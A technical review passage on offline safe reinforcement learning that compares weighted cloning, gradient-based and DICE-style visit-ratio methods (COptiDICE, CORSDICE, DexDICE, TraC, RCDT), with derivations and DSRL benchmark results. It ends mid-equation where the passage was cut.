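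Park and colleagues compared weighted cloning with a method that follows the gradient of the value estimates and adds a cloning term, using tasks without safety rules and the same value estimates for both methods. The gradient method was as good or better in 15 of 16 settings. Its lead was largest on data from exploratory policies, where it scored 191 against 99 on a walking task. They recommend always using the gradient method, but they measured reward, not safety. A policy that relies more on its value estimates may also be more affected by their errors about danger.

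### The case for weighting

Weighted cloning evaluates only recorded actions, whereas a gradient step follows the slope of the estimated values away from them. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) uses weighting to stay within the convex hull of the recorded actions, meaning the actions themselves and everything between them. Park and colleagues consider this a limitation because the best action may lie outside the hull. The hull can also include unsafe actions, as in the earlier example of drivers who pass an obstacle on either side, where steering between the two paths causes a collision.

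The slope is harder to learn than the value, because a small error in the value can produce a large error in the slope. For example, an error of 0.01·sin(1000a) never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10. *RankQ* (2026) found sharp spikes in the slopes of deliberately pessimistic value estimates during offline training. FOCAL uses a different kind of estimate, but its hazard values span the same range as FISOR's, so they probably change steeply near the boundary.

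Slopes are least reliable away from the data. In *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026) steered a generative model with slopes taken at half-finished, noisy actions, which the value network had not been trained on. In a simple example with a known best action, the model produced the wrong action however strongly they steered it. FOCAL's reconstruction term makes this error less likely by keeping actions close to recorded ones.

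Methods that follow the gradient can also be unstable. When Dong and colleagues trained an earlier gradient-based method to handle a can with a robot arm, its success rate fell from over 80% to near zero, even though the method clipped its gradients. Its target policy is the behaviour policy multiplied by an exponential of the value, the same form as in weighted cloning. The instability can therefore come from the target policy as well as from the use of weights in training.

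Weighting may not keep a policy as close to the data as its defenders suggest. In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) defined a region meant to contain 95% of a cloned policy's actions. The cloned policy's actions fell outside it 6.8% of the time, compared with 16.8% for a gradient method with a cloning term and 31.3% for advantage weighting. But an action outside the region may still be in the data, so a weighted policy that had correctly learned to prefer a rare, good action would also score high on this measure.

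Lin and colleagues conclude instead that value estimates should be kept out of policy training. They train a policy to imitate the data, generate several candidate actions from it at run time and take the one with the highest estimated value. With values from implicit Q-learning, this raised average success on 30 goal-reaching tasks from 48% to 68%. It also limits the damage from a wrong estimate, because choosing among N independent candidates can multiply an action's probability by at most N. In a safety task, however, the candidates would be as unsafe as the actions in the data.

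*Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines the two approaches. It first improves each action within a small neighbourhood of the recorded one, then imitates the improved actions with exponential weights. This can find better actions than those in the data, but errors can enter through both the search and the weights.

### What FOCAL's theory covers

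For FOCAL, Keswani and colleagues prove that the variance of the policy update is at most

λ² · F · (average variance of the value error)

where λ is the step size and F, the trace of the Fisher information, measures how sensitively the distribution of generated actions responds to the network's parameters. Doubling the standard deviation of the error raises this bound fourfold. For an unclipped exponential weight, going from a ratio of 1 to a ratio of 2 raises the variance more than 600-fold.

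The result compares how fast the two variances grow, not how large they are. It assumes that the value error has a finite mean and variance for every action, that the decoder's output changes at a bounded rate with its parameters, and that the decoder adds normally distributed noise of a fixed size to its output. The bound on F grows as that noise shrinks, and it includes a term for the encoder that the proof leaves unbounded. The training loss evaluates the decoder's output without this noise, so the theorem describes a smoothed version of the actual update, and the smoothing evens out small, steep errors like the sine wave above. The exponential formula also leaves out the ceiling that practical methods put on the weights.

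A separate result bounds the distance between the training target and the recorded action. If the slopes of the reward and hazard values never exceed L_r and L_h, the distance in a feasible state is at most λ_r L_r/2, and the hazard rises by at most λ_r L_r L_h/2. The target can still be unsafe within these bounds. For example, if the hazard rises from −1 to 25 over half a unit of steering, its slope is 52, and a shift of 0.05 could raise it from −1 to 1.6.

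These limits apply only to training targets, not to the deployed policy's actions. At run time, FOCAL draws 16 random codes, decodes them into candidate actions and discards those with an estimated hazard above zero. If this rules out every candidate, it takes the one with the lowest estimated hazard. Safety depends heavily on the range of the codes. On CarGoal1, the policy exceeded the cost budget with all three fixed ranges that Keswani and colleagues tried, at normalised costs between 1.36 and 1.63. A range that narrowed near danger reduced the cost to 0.80.

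The check on candidates also relies on the hazard estimates. In three tasks where violations occurred, FOCAL had classified the action as safe at 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps that preceded or included a violation. Some of those actions may have been safe when taken, and a later mistake may have caused the violation. Keswani and colleagues state that FOCAL does not guarantee safety at every state once deployed.

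## Weights computed from how often a policy visits each pair

FAWAC and FISOR compute their weights from estimated advantages, which compare the actions available in one state. Other methods weight each state-action pair by its visit ratio, which is how often the new policy should visit the pair divided by how often the dataset contains it. Visit ratios also account for which states the policy reaches, so one can in principle use the same weights to estimate the finished policy's cost.

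### The linear programme

The visit frequency of a pair under a policy is

d(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies of all pairs add up to 1. The policy's average reward per step is then Σ d(s,a) r(s,a), and its average cost is Σ d(s,a) c(s,a), with later steps counting for less in both. A budget κ on the total discounted cost becomes a limit ĉ = (1 − γ)κ on the average cost per step. With γ = 0.99, a budget of 10 corresponds to a limit of 0.1.

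Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, treat the frequencies themselves as the unknowns:

maximise Σ d(s,a) r(s,a) − α Σ d_D(s,a) f(d(s,a)/d_D(s,a))

subject to Σ d(s,a) c(s,a) ≤ ĉ,

Σ_a d(s',a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s') + γ Σ_{s,a} d(s,a) T(s'|s,a) for every state s',

and d(s,a) ≥ 0

Here d_D(s,a) is the pair's share of the dataset, p₀ is the distribution of starting states, and T(s'|s,a) is the probability of the next state s'. The function f is convex with f(1) = 0, so the second term of the objective penalises departures from the data, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

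The middle constraint, the flow condition, requires visits to a state to equal the visits that start there plus those that arrive from other states. Without it, the best solution would visit the most rewarding pairs, such as those in the last metre before a goal, as often as the cost limit and the penalty allow, while leaving out the drive needed to get there. Any frequencies that satisfy the flow condition belong to a real policy, which takes action a in state s with probability d(s,a) / Σ_a' d(s,a').

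With α = 0, everything in the problem is linear in d, so it is a linear programme. Adding the penalty keeps the problem convex.

### Deriving the weight

The transition probabilities T are unknown, so an algorithm cannot solve the programme as it stands. Lee and colleagues attach a multiplier λ to the cost limit and a multiplier ν(s) to each state's flow condition. (In FAWAC's notation, ν was the cost multiplier. Here that role belongs to λ.) Collecting all the terms that contain d(s,a) gives each pair the score

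e(s,a) = r(s,a) − λc(s,a) + γν(s') − ν(s)

where ν(s') stands for its average over the possible next states. The multiplier ν(s) acts like the value of a state when the reward is r − λc, so e is an advantage that combines reward and cost.

Replacing d(s,a) with w(s,a) d_D(s,a), where w is the visit ratio, turns the sums over all pairs into averages over the dataset:

average of [w e − α f(w)] + (1 − γ) · average of ν(s₀) + λĉ

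The first average runs over the records and the second over the starting states s₀. For fixed ν and λ, each pair's weight can now be chosen separately. Setting the derivative e − αf'(w) to zero and ruling out negative frequencies gives

w(s,a) = max(0, (f')⁻¹(e(s,a)/α))

where (f')⁻¹ is the inverse of the derivative of f. What remains is a single convex minimisation over ν and λ. More conventional constrained methods have to train a policy, a value function and a cost multiplier against one another, which can be unstable. COptiDICE trains its policy by weighted cloning with w as the weight. The derivation assumes that the data contain every pair, and otherwise applies to the problem restricted to the recorded ones.

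### A worked example

With f(x) = (x − 1)²/2, the derivative is x − 1, so the weight is max(0, 1 + e/α). The table uses α = 1 and sets the ν terms to zero.

| Pair | λ = 0 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1, cost 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reward 0.4, cost 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The costly pair's weight falls to zero once λ reaches 2, whereas an exponential weight would only have become small. The weight also grows in proportion to the score, so an error of 0.5 in e changes it by at most 0.5 here, while an error in an exponent would multiply the weight. A smaller α makes the weights more sensitive to errors in e, and at α = 0.1 the same error could change the weight by 5.

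The shape of the weight depends on f. Choosing f(x) = x log x gives w = exp(e/α − 1), which is again exponential. For their simulated robots, Lee and colleagues combined two functions so that the weight is exp(e/α) when e is negative and 1 + e/α otherwise. This weight grows only linearly when scores are positive, and it is never exactly zero. In the example, the costly pair would have a weight of 0.22 at λ = 2.5.

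The ν terms make the weights consistent with one another. Suppose the two pairs cover the only two actions in a single state that always leads back to itself, and each pair makes up half of the data. True visit ratios must then average 1, but the weights of 2 and 1.4 average 1.7. Minimising over ν subtracts 0.7 from both, giving 1.3 and 0.7.

### Estimating cost from the same weights

Since d = w d_D, the new policy's average cost is the average of w(s,a) c(s,a) over the dataset, so the cost multiplier λ can be found without running the policy. In the single-state example at λ = 0, the average cost is half of 1.3, or 0.65 per step, compared with 0.5 in the data. If the limit is 0.3, λ rises to 1.4, where the weights are 0.6 and 1.4 and the estimated cost equals the limit.

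Estimating visit ratios from records whose behaviour policy is unknown goes back at least to *DualDICE* (2019), which used the ratios to evaluate a given policy. COptiDICE estimates them while choosing the policy.

Estimates from limited data have errors, however, and Lee and colleagues point out that these errors matter more for cost than for reward. Reward estimates only need to rank actions correctly, but the cost estimate must be accurate in absolute terms because the program compares it with a fixed limit. When reward and cost conflict, the program also raises λ only until the estimated cost meets the limit. This leaves no margin, so any underestimate means the policy violates the limit.

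COptiDICE therefore replaces the estimate with a pessimistic one. It reweights the records to make the policy's estimated cost as high as possible, while keeping the reweighted data within a Kullback-Leibler divergence ε of the original data and ensuring that the resulting visits still satisfy the flow condition. Suppose 10% of the records have a weighted cost of 1 and the rest have none, so the plain estimate is 0.1. Ignoring the flow condition, an ε of 0.01 allows the share of costly records to rise to about 14.5%, which makes the pessimistic estimate about 0.145. If the limit is 0.1, COptiDICE keeps raising λ until the pessimistic estimate falls to that level.

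Recomputing the visit ratios for each reweighting would make this search slow, so Lee and colleagues hold them fixed. The search then reduces to another minimisation over the dataset. Its formula includes the logarithm of an average, which the program estimates from batches of 1,024 records instead of the whole dataset. These estimates are too low on average, which weakens the pessimism slightly.

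Lee and colleagues tested both versions on 10,000 randomly generated problems with 50 states, four actions and a cost limit of 0.1. When the behaviour policy had a cost of 0.09, the version with the plain estimate violated the limit less than a method that fitted a model to the data and solved it exactly, and the pessimistic version was even stricter. When the behaviour policy had a cost of 0.11, staying close to the data kept the learned policy close to unsafe behaviour. Only the pessimistic version generally met the limit, and it gave up some reward to do this when there were very few trajectories.

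The results were similar on four simulated control tasks in which 80% of the recorded trajectories were safe. The plain version often exceeded the limit, while the pessimistic one stayed within it more reliably and earned much more reward than cloning. On a walking task, rewards and costs rose for every method as the share of safe trajectories fell to 50% and then 20%. A larger ε made the policy more cautious.

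### States in which every action has weight zero

If the best policy never visits a state, all the visit ratios in that state are zero. The formula for the policy then divides zero by zero, and weighted cloning ignores every record from the state. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a small grid world, where OptiDICE, the version of COptiDICE without costs, left some cells with no defined action. According to the paper, the problem grows with the number of states.

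An ideal policy would never reach such a state, but a trained network makes mistakes and may end up there anyway. Earlier methods for finite action sets pick actions at random in these states, which is a poor strategy if the state is dangerous. FISOR became much less safe when records from infeasible states had zero weight, so ignoring a dangerous state's records could do similar harm here. COptiDICE's combined penalty function avoids weights of exactly zero, but the weights in rarely visited states can still be too small for the network to learn much from those records.

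### The semi-gradient shortcut

OptiDICE has also performed poorly on large problems with continuous actions. One reason is that every record's score contains both +γν(s') and −ν(s), so training on it pushes ν(s') and ν(s) in opposite directions. When s and s' are similar, a neural network can hardly make both changes.

A popular remedy is to treat the value of the next state as fixed during each update, as most deep reinforcement learning does. This is a semi-gradient method, because it follows only part of the gradient. Kim and colleagues study a simple version, SemiDICE, which alternates between two fits over the dataset:

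minimise the average of ν(s) + αf*((Q(s,a) − ν(s))/α) over ν

minimise the average of (r + γν(s') − Q(s,a))² over Q

Here f*(y) is the largest value of xy − f(x) for x ≥ 0, and the weight is max(0, (f')⁻¹((Q − ν)/α)). The separate function Q averages over chance outcomes, as in implicit Q-learning, whereas COptiDICE's weights favour transitions that happened to turn out well.

On nine simulated walking tasks without safety rules, SemiDICE averaged a score of 75 and OptiDICE 49. But the shortcut changes what the weights mean. The derivative of f* is the weight itself, so setting the derivative of the first loss with respect to ν(s) to zero gives

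Σ_a π_β(a|s) w(s,a) = 1

for every state. This makes π_β(a|s) w(s,a) a valid policy, so w is the ratio of action probabilities, π(a|s)/π_β(a|s). The weights no longer depend on how often the new policy reaches the state, and in general they violate the flow condition.

In theory, this makes no difference to weighted cloning, because only the ratios between weights in the same state matter. It also prevents the zero-weight problem, since weights that average 1 in each state cannot all be zero. But the cost estimate is no longer valid.

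Suppose half of the recorded drivers turn onto an icy road, where each step costs 0.2 on average whatever the driver does, and the other half take a road with no cost. The average cost in the data is then 0.1 per step. A new policy turns onto the icy road 90% of the time and then drives exactly like the recorded drivers. Ignoring discounting and the step at the junction, its true cost is 0.9·0.2 = 0.18 per step. But the ratios of action probabilities on the icy road are all 1, so the estimate stays at 0.1. With a limit of 0.12, the program would not raise λ, although the policy's true cost is 50% above the limit.

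Kim and colleagues checked the result on 300 random problems with 30 states each. As predicted, OptiDICE's weights satisfied the flow condition, while SemiDICE's weights violated it and averaged 1 in each state. They also show that one of the methods in *Dual RL* (2023) produces a constant multiple of the action ratios. A related method, ODICE, generally produces neither kind of ratio. Estimating costs from such weights therefore requires knowing how the algorithm computed its gradients.

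### Whether action ratios also make worse policies

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Discriminator Weighted Imitation Perspective for Reinforcement Learning*, independently derived the same result for reward alone, but they see a drawback in using action ratios for cloning. These ratios give positive weight to actions in states that a good policy would never visit. A network that treats similar states alike may then repeat poor actions from those states in the states that a good policy does visit. Kim and colleagues instead consider it an advantage that every recorded state contributes to training.

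Xu and colleagues' method, IDRL, recovers the visit ratios, removes all records with a ratio of zero, and repeats the process on the remaining data. On the walking tasks it averaged 90.8, compared with 56.8 when it used action ratios to remove records. Part of this gap arises because action ratios can delete a step from the middle of a good trajectory, which leaves no next step from which to estimate the value of the step before it.

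A single round with visit ratios scored 73.2. SQL, an earlier method that removes no records and uses weights close to action ratios, scored 83.2 on the same tasks. So the evidence favours visit ratios for filtering a dataset, but does not clearly favour them for weighting it once. In a safety task, records from bad states may also be worth keeping, since they may contain the actions that lead out of those states.

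### CORSDICE's repair

Kim and colleagues keep SemiDICE for learning the policy and add a separate calculation for its cost. A visit ratio is the product of two factors:

w(s,a) = w(s) · w(a|s)

SemiDICE gives w(a|s), the ratio of action probabilities. The missing factor w(s) is how often the new policy visits a state divided by how often the data contain it. On the icy road, w(s) is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, which raises the estimated cost from 0.1 to the correct 0.18.

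Once the policy is fixed, the flow condition determines w(s) completely. To solve for it from samples, Kim and colleagues add a convex penalty, which cannot change the answer because only one answer satisfies the condition. The same steps as before then lead to a new multiplier μ(s) and the formula

w(s) = max(0, (f')⁻¹(A(s)))

where A(s) is the average of w(a|s)(γμ(s') − μ(s)) over the recorded actions and next states. Many states appear only once in the data, and putting a single sample into a curved function in place of the average would bias the result. A separate network therefore learns A(s) by ordinary regression.

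The full algorithm, CORSDICE, repeats four updates. It improves the action ratios for the reward r − λc, estimates w(s), adjusts λ according to the average of w(s)w(a|s)c(s,a), and trains the policy by weighted cloning. The cloning step uses only w(a|s), so training still includes every recorded state, even those where w(s) is zero.

### How accurate the estimates are

To test the repair, Kim and colleagues trained SemiDICE policies without safety rules for three simulated robots, estimated each policy's discounted return from the data, and compared the estimate with the return from running the policy. The table gives the root mean square error of the estimates. IHOPE is another method that derives visit ratios from action ratios.

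| Robot | Action ratios only | CORSDICE's repair | *DualDICE* | IHOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 90.6 | 20.7 | 58.1 | 78.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 87.6 | 26.4 | 162.8 | 57.9 |
| Walker2d | 111.6 | 9.2 | 20.5 | 90.0 |

The repair reduced the error by 70% to 92% and was the most accurate method on all three robots. It uses only recorded actions, whereas *DualDICE* needs values for actions that the new policy would take, which may not be in the data.

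The test measured only reward. The same formula applies to cost, but costs can be rarer and more concentrated than rewards, so the errors could differ. Che, Chan and colleagues (2025) give further reason for caution in *AVG-DICE*. They observe that methods for estimating such ratios struggle to beat simpler baselines, and the best settings for their own estimator varied substantially with the discount factor.

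CORSDICE uses a plain cost estimate, without COptiDICE's pessimistic reweighting, so an underestimate still leads directly to a violation. Kim and colleagues also convert the budget for a whole episode into a discounted limit by assuming that costs are spread evenly over time, so a policy that becomes dangerous only late in a long episode would barely raise the discounted estimate.

### Results on DSRL

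CORSDICE's average cost was within the budget on all 38 DSRL tasks. COptiDICE's average cost exceeded the budget in all three simulators. The table compares CORSDICE with cloning only the safe trajectories.

| Simulator | Reward, CORSDICE | Reward, safe cloning | Cost, CORSDICE | Cost, safe cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
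| MetaDrive | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.18 |

Safe cloning exceeded the budget on eight tasks. Its average reward was lower than CORSDICE's in every simulator, most clearly on MetaDrive, where it left most of the budget unused.

The perfect safety record is partly due to how Kim and colleagues selected the results. For each task, they searched over values of α and reported the highest reward among the policies that proved safe in the simulator, which someone with only a dataset could not do. CORSDICE's cost was at least 0.9 on ten tasks, as expected when the search favours high-reward policies that are only just safe. Every method had the same search budget, so the ranking is more informative than the count of safe tasks.

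The benchmark also does not isolate the effect of the repair, because it does not test CORSDICE with the invalid cost estimate. A separate test gives more direct evidence that the cost estimate works. When Kim and colleagues tightened the budget, CORSDICE's cost fell with it, while the costs of other methods sometimes rose.

D-CORSDICE, a version of CORSDICE with a diffusion model, stayed within budgets of 5 or 10 on all 26 tasks, as did FISOR in its published results. D-CORSDICE earned more reward than FISOR on BulletSafetyGym (0.47 against 0.39) and MetaDrive (0.43 against 0.36), and about the same on SafetyGymnasium (0.29 against 0.30). FISOR used the same inverse temperatures for every task, while D-CORSDICE's settings came from a search, so the difference in reward may partly reflect tuning.

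### DexDICE: safe demonstrations in place of a cost estimate

*DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) uses no reward or cost labels and does not estimate cost. It starts from a few cautious demonstrations, a few fast ones that may be unsafe, and a large unlabelled dataset. It then finds visit frequencies as close as possible to those of the fast demonstrations, subject to the flow condition and to a rule that the policy may visit only pairs that cautious demonstrators might also visit. The rule does not limit how often the policy visits those pairs, so the policy does not have to be as slow as the cautious demonstrators.

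The resulting weight is

w(s,a) = exp(γν(s') − ν(s) + log(d_P(s,a)/d_U(s,a)) + λ·1_safe(s,a) − 1)

where d_P and d_U are the frequencies of a pair in the fast demonstrations and in the unlabelled data. The term 1_safe equals 1 if a pair resembles the cautious demonstrations and 0 otherwise. A classifier makes this decision, with a threshold that rejects about 1% of the cautious pairs. Passing it multiplies a pair's weight by exp(λ). Since an exponential is never zero, no finite λ removes the other pairs completely.

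With ten demonstrations of each kind per task, DexDICE stayed within the cost limit on 31 of the 38 DSRL tasks. A method that instead penalised departures from the cautious demonstrations stayed within the limit on 32 tasks but earned less reward in every simulator. On SafetyGymnasium, for example, it earned 0.27, compared with 0.37 for DexDICE. That method trained only on the cautious demonstrations, and a variant that used all the data stayed within the limit on only 12 tasks.

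Seo and colleagues also trained a wheeled robot on 114 joystick runs by one operator. The robot reached its goal in all ten trials without coming too close to an obstacle. It took 17 seconds on average, compared with 36 for a policy cloned from the cautious runs. With only ten trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about a quarter.

They prove that, with high probability, a policy that stays exactly within the estimated safe pairs never visits an unsafe one. The proof assumes that everything the cautious demonstrators might do is safe and that the classifier's errors are small. It does not cover the deployed policy, which can leave the estimated safe pairs because weighted cloning produces a Gaussian policy that gives every action some probability. Moving each proposed action to a nearby safe pair reduces this problem, but the robot may reach states where no such pair exists.

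## Weighting single steps or whole trajectories

FAWAC, FISOR and COptiDICE weight single state-action pairs, so two steps of the same trajectory can get very different weights. Another approach scores each trajectory as a whole and gives all its steps the same weight. The simplest example is safe cloning, which keeps only the trajectories within budget.

A trajectory weight still changes the policy one state at a time. If W(τ) is the weight of run τ, each record of action a in state s carries the weight of its run, so the identity for weighted cloning becomes

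π(a|s) ∝ π_β(a|s) · (average of W(τ) over the runs that took a in s)

An action's weight therefore depends on how the runs that contain it turned out, so the method needs only the total reward and cost of each run, not estimated values. But when a mistake makes a run go badly, the good steps in that run lose weight too, and a reckless step gains weight if its run happens to turn out well. Unlike implicit Q-learning, the method also cannot favour a route that joins the good parts of two mediocre runs.

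### TraC: learning from bad runs as well as good ones

Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, present TraC, a forerunner of their method PreSa. TraC sorts the runs into two sets. The desirable set contains the runs within budget that have the highest returns. The undesirable set contains all runs over budget, together with the safe runs that have the lowest returns. A desirable run with return v(τ) gets the weight

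w(τ) = δ + (1 − δ) · (v(τ) − v_min) / (v_max − v_min)

where v_min and v_max are the lowest and highest returns in the dataset. With δ = 0.5, the weight is 1 for the highest return and 0.75 for one halfway up the scale. For undesirable safe runs the scale is reversed, so the lowest return gets the highest weight. Unsafe runs all get a weight of 1, whatever their return.

TraC scores each run with ψ, which PreSa later adopted. The score is positive when the new policy makes the run's actions more probable overall than the cloned policy π_ref does, and β sets its scale, as in PreSa. The logistic function σ turns the score into a number between 0 and 1. Training minimises −λ_d w log σ(ψ) for desirable runs and −λ_u w log(1 − σ(ψ)) for undesirable ones, where λ_d and λ_u balance the sizes of the two sets. If the undesirable runs were instead subtracted from the cloning objective, training could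 improve the objective forever by making one bad action ever less likely, because log π has no lower limit.

Differentiating these losses gives the weight of each step in a cloning update:

desirable run: λ_d w γ^t β (1 − σ(ψ))

undesirable run: −λ_u w γ^t β σ(ψ)

TraC is thus a form of weighted cloning in which the weights change during training and can be negative. At the start, π equals π_ref, so ψ is 0 and σ(ψ) is 0.5. Once ψ for a bad run has fallen to −4, σ(ψ) is 0.018, and the push away from that run has less than 4% of its initial strength. Apart from discounting, the push is the same for every step of the run, including the harmless ones.

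Negative weights can push a policy towards actions that are not in the data, which positive weights cannot do in theory. TraC's policy is a Gaussian with a fixed spread, so making a bad action less likely moves the policy's mean away from that action, whether or not the data contain actions near the new mean. This may explain why training on the undesirable set alone gave very low rewards and, on the task AntCircle, very high costs. Training on both sets worked best on the three tasks that Gong and colleagues tested. Without the cloned starting policy, the average reward on BulletSafetyGym fell from 0.61 to 0.12, and the average cost rose from 0.52 to 2.71.

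The weights within the desirable set matter less than which runs are in the set. Raising δ from 0.7 to 1, which gives all desirable runs the same weight, lowered the reward from 0.47 to 0.46 on AntCircle, from 0.20 to 0.14 on CarPush1 and from 0.74 to 0.65 on a MetaDrive task. All six policies stayed within budget.

### RCDT: one weight from return and cost

The Constrained Decision Transformer, or CDT, is a sequence model that predicts the next action from recent steps, the reward still to earn and the cost still allowed. Its user can therefore request a different budget without retraining. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show why such requests can fail. They bound the gap between the requested and actual totals by a multiple of

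ε (1/p + 2) H²

where p is the probability that the behaviour policy produces the requested combination of reward and cost, ε is the chance that a step departs from its usual outcome, and H is the length of the run. If 1% of runs match the request instead of 50%, the bound is about 25 times looser.

Their method, RCDT, gives more weight to the runs worth imitating:

W(τ) = exp(k_r R(τ)) · σ(k_c (c_lim − C(τ)))

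R(τ) and C(τ) are the run's total reward and cost, c_lim is a reference cost, and k_r and k_c set how strongly each total affects the weight. With k_c = 0.1, the cost factor is 0.88 for a run 20 below the reference, 0.5 at the reference and 0.12 for a run 20 above it. Far above the reference, the factor is approximately exp(−k_c(C − c_lim)). The weight is then exponential in return minus a multiple of cost, as in FAWAC, so a high enough return can still outweigh a violation.

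RCDT also rewards actions with a high estimated value and penalises those with a high estimated cost, so it is not a pure weighting method. Bai and colleagues compared it with other methods on 34 DSRL tasks. The table gives average normalised reward and cost.

| Simulator | Safe cloning | CDT | TraC | RCDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium | 0.40 / 0.74 | 0.55 / 1.09 | 0.46 / 0.93 | 0.59 / 0.95 |
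| BulletSafetyGym | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.61 / 0.77 | 0.61 / 0.56 | 0.63 / 0.68 |
| MetaDrive | 0.18 / 0.58 | 0.40 / 0.95 | 0.53 / 0.54 | 0.69 / 0.71 |

RCDT earned the most reward in every simulator. It used a single policy for all three budgets, whereas TraC needs a separate policy for each. RCDT exceeded the budget on five of the 34 tasks and TraC on four. The comparison leaves out the four Button tasks, on which Haroon and Fleming later measured CDT's cost at 3.7 to 4.7 times the budget.

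In a smaller test on three velocity tasks, removing the weight while keeping the rest of RCDT lowered the reward by only 0.01 on each task but raised the cost from 0.46 to 0.76 on Swimmer and from 0.45 to 0.78 on Hopper. The weight mostly reduced cost in this test, whereas Bai and colleagues credit it mainly with avoiding overly cautious policies. All the versions stayed within the cost limit, so the test gives no evidence about tasks where safety is hard to achieve.

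### The corridor proof

Haroon and Fleming argue that step weights have a structural weakness and prove it for a simple corridor. A run has T steps. Each step offers a safe action with no cost and a risky one with a cost of 1, and both lead to the next position. In their simulation, 20% of the runs come from an expert who always acts safely, and the rest come from a policy that acts safely 70% of the time, independently at each step.

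The state records only the position in the corridor, so a policy that sees nothing else cannot tell whose run it is continuing. At every position, the share of safe actions is 0.2 + 0.8·0.7 = 0.76. If the safe action has W times the weight of the risky one, the cloned policy takes it with probability

p = 0.76W / (0.76W + 0.24)

and a whole run is safe with probability p^T.

| Weight ratio W | Safe action at each step | Whole run safe, T = 100 | Whole run safe, T = 1,000 |
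|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 1 in a trillion | practically 0 |
| 20 | 0.984 | 0.21 | 2 in 10 million |
| 400 | 0.9992 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| 3,000 | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The ratio needed for a given chance of a safe run grows in proportion to T, so any fixed ratio fails in a long enough corridor. Cloning only the zero-cost runs works at any length because those runs contain no risky actions. This requires only one zero-cost run, and about one in 70,000 datasets of 50 runs would contain no expert run.

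The proof covers positive weights with a limited ratio. Giving the risky action zero weight also makes every run safe, so a hard gate like FISOR's would solve the corridor by weighting single steps, as would cloning short segments that incur no cost. The corridor example therefore illustrates the difference between hard selection and soft weighting more than the difference between weighting trajectories and weighting steps.

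A ceiling on the weights does not always limit their ratio either, because an exponential weight can also be very small. At a temperature of 0.1, the weight exp(−c/0.1) is 1 for the safe action and about 1/22,000 for the risky one. A ceiling of 20 would leave both weights unchanged, and 98.6% of 1,000-step runs would be safe.

The corridor also has a budget of zero, whereas DSRL limits the average cost. With a ratio of 20, the cloned policy's expected cost over 1,000 steps is 15.5, compared with 240 for plain cloning. The policy with a ratio of 20 would count as safe under a budget of 20, even though nearly all of its runs include a violation.

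### Testing step weights with exact scores

In real tasks, a cost often arrives later than the mistake that caused it, so the corridor example alone doesn't show whether it is better to weight single steps or whole trajectories. Haroon and Fleming compared the two on nine DSRL tasks. Their score is a value V(s) that depends only on the state. They train V on pairs of 30-step clips, labelled only by which clip is safer, with the same kind of formula that OSIL uses to compare clips.

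The step-weighted version uses V to compute an advantage for each step, then clones with exponential weights, using a temperature of 0.1 and capping the weights at 20. To test whether errors in V caused any failures, Haroon and Fleming replaced V with two exact scores: the true cost of each step and the true discounted future cost. The trajectory filter averages V over each trajectory and clones the trajectories with the highest averages. The table gives raw reward and cost. The cost budget is 20 for the first five tasks and 25 for the others.

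| Task | Plain cloning | Step weights, learned value | Step weights, exact step cost | Step weights, exact future cost | Trajectory filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2596 / 106 | 544 / 0 | 2721 / 235 | 2734 / 297 | 2124 / 3 |
| Walker2d | 2698 / 10 | 2724 / 7 | 2699 / 24 | 2684 / 50 | 2661 / 1 |
| Ant | 2876 / 175 | 2293 / 0 | 2929 / 169 | 2948 / 251 | 2499 / 1 |
| Hopper | 993 / 131 | 76 / 18 | 817 / 85 | 968 / 64 | 998 / 3 |
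| Swimmer | 120 / 92 | 15 / 1 | 99 / 19 | 92 / 56 | 116 / 59 |
| CarGoal1 | 15.6 / 22.4 | 10.2 / 14.0 | 16.2 / 22.9 | 16.0 / 19.4 | 8.5 / 7.9 |
| CarGoal2 | 6.0 / 38.5 | 6.3 / 29.4 | 7.7 / 37.7 | 8.1 / 35.7 | 3.7 / 19.4 |
| PointGoal1 | 17.5 / 36.9 | 13.7 / 22.1 | 18.4 / 35.0 | 18.1 / 32.8 | 7.2 / 8.7 |
| PointGoal2 | 15.0 / 76.6 | 6.7 / 50.0 | 15.4 / 83.7 | 14.5 / 73.6 | 6.2 / 20.8 |

Haroon and Fleming conclude that weighting single steps fails even with an exact value. It did mostly fail with exact scores, staying within budget on two tasks with the step cost and on one with the future cost. But with the learned value, step weights stayed within budget on seven of the nine tasks, compared with eight for the trajectory filter. The paper says that no step-level method made a difference on PointGoal1, but its results show that step weights cut the cost there from 37 to 22.

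The stronger objection to the step weights is that they achieved safety on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Swimmer by giving up most of the reward. With a reward of 76 instead of 993, the Hopper hardly moves. The filter kept nearly all the reward on Hopper and most of it on HalfCheetah. On CarGoal1 and PointGoal1, however, the step weights earned more reward than the filter and still stayed within budget.

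Surprisingly, a learned score worked better than the true cost. Haroon and Fleming explain that the learned value falls as a violation approaches, giving an early warning, whereas the step cost is zero until the violation happens. But the future cost also gives an early warning, and it did no better than the step cost.

The way the advantage is formed could be another cause. A value that depends only on the state does not compare actions directly, so a natural choice of advantage is the change in value from one state to the next. If C_t is the exact future cost at step t and V is its negative, this change is

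V_{t+1} − V_t = C_t − C_{t+1} = c_t − (1 − γ)C_{t+1}

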